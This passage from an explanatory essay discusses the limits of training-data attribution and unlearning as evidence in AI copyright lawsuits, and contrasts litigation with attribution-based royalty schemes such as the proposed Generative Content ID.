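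A court is unlikely to order a developer to retrain its model, because discovery does not ordinarily require a party to create new evidence. The order would also be hard to justify as proportionate, since statutory damages in the United States are capped at $150,000 per work, even for wilful infringement, and training a large commercial model costs far more. Thousands of authors suing together would have a stronger argument, but retraining without all their books would show only the books' combined effect.

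If a developer didn't save the random seed or the order of the data, an expert can't repeat the training run, and a court order can't recover those records. A court can penalize a party that loses data it should have kept for a lawsuit, but the developer may have discarded the records before anyone thought of suing.

Ranking a whole training set would also take a lot of computing. By a common rule of thumb, measuring a model's loss on a text takes about a third as much computing as training on it. Mirrored unlearning measures loss twice for every training example, so for the first disputed output it could take about two-thirds of the computing used to train the model, assuming the model trained on each example once.

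The songwriter doesn't need to rank the whole training set. Her expert could use controls, as in the membership test on Wikipedia passages, and score only her song and 999 comparable ones, chosen before anyone sees the results. That would take a tiny fraction of the computing. If her song came first, the model's lyric would be unusually closely tied to it. For the comparison to be fair, though, the controls here would also have to be in the training data.

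The developer can run any of these tests without asking anyone, so it may have run others that it hasn't mentioned. A favourable result from the developer is therefore hard to assess unless the claimant's expert can repeat the test.

### Paying royalties instead

Many of these objections matter less if attribution is used only to divide money. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a royalty scheme for AI music called Generative Content ID. It is based on YouTube's Content ID, which detects copyrighted music in uploaded videos and gives the owners a share of the revenue. Generative Content ID would estimate how each generated piece would have changed without particular songs in the training data, then pay the owners of the most influential songs.

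Deng and colleagues calculated attribution scores with gradient-based methods, and the scores correlated reasonably well with the results of retraining. They also compared the scores with how similar the music sounded, and found that the two matched for the most influential songs but agreed poorly overall. They conclude that similarity can identify the clearest cases of memorization but is a poor basis for royalties, because it misses the many songs that each help the model a little.

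A royalty scheme can tolerate large random errors because it adds up many outputs. Suppose a song's true share of the influence on each output is 0.01 percent, but the estimate for a single output is typically off by 0.1 percentage points. That error is ten times the true share, so the estimate for any one output is useless. But if the errors are independent, the typical error in the average over 10,000 outputs is only 0.001 points. If those outputs earned $1 million, the songwriter should get $100 and would typically get within about $10 of that.

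A lawsuit over one lyric concerns a single work, so errors in attribution scores cannot average out as they might across many works. An error could make a developer pay for copying that never happened, or deny the songwriter compensation for copying that did.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction, such as the underpayment of songs that appear on many web pages. Songs that rank highly for every output would also be consistently overpaid, and some owners would try to manipulate their scores. Still, the parties to a royalty scheme can agree to accept a rough formula. Spotify already pays by each track's share of total streams, which is simple to calculate but sends part of a subscriber's fee to artists they never play.

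Deng and colleagues also suggest that their method could help with the legal question of access, which they describe as whether a training example directly influenced an output. That description is closer to copying in fact, and the developer's training records can prove access without an attribution score.

Their simulations give another reason to treat royalties and liability separately. The rule for turning scores into payments strongly affected how unequal musicians' incomes were, and they suggest that platforms could adjust the rule to spread the money more widely or concentrate it. A statement crediting the songwriter with 2 percent of a lyric would therefore partly reflect the platform's pay policy, and would be weak evidence that the lyric was copied from her song.
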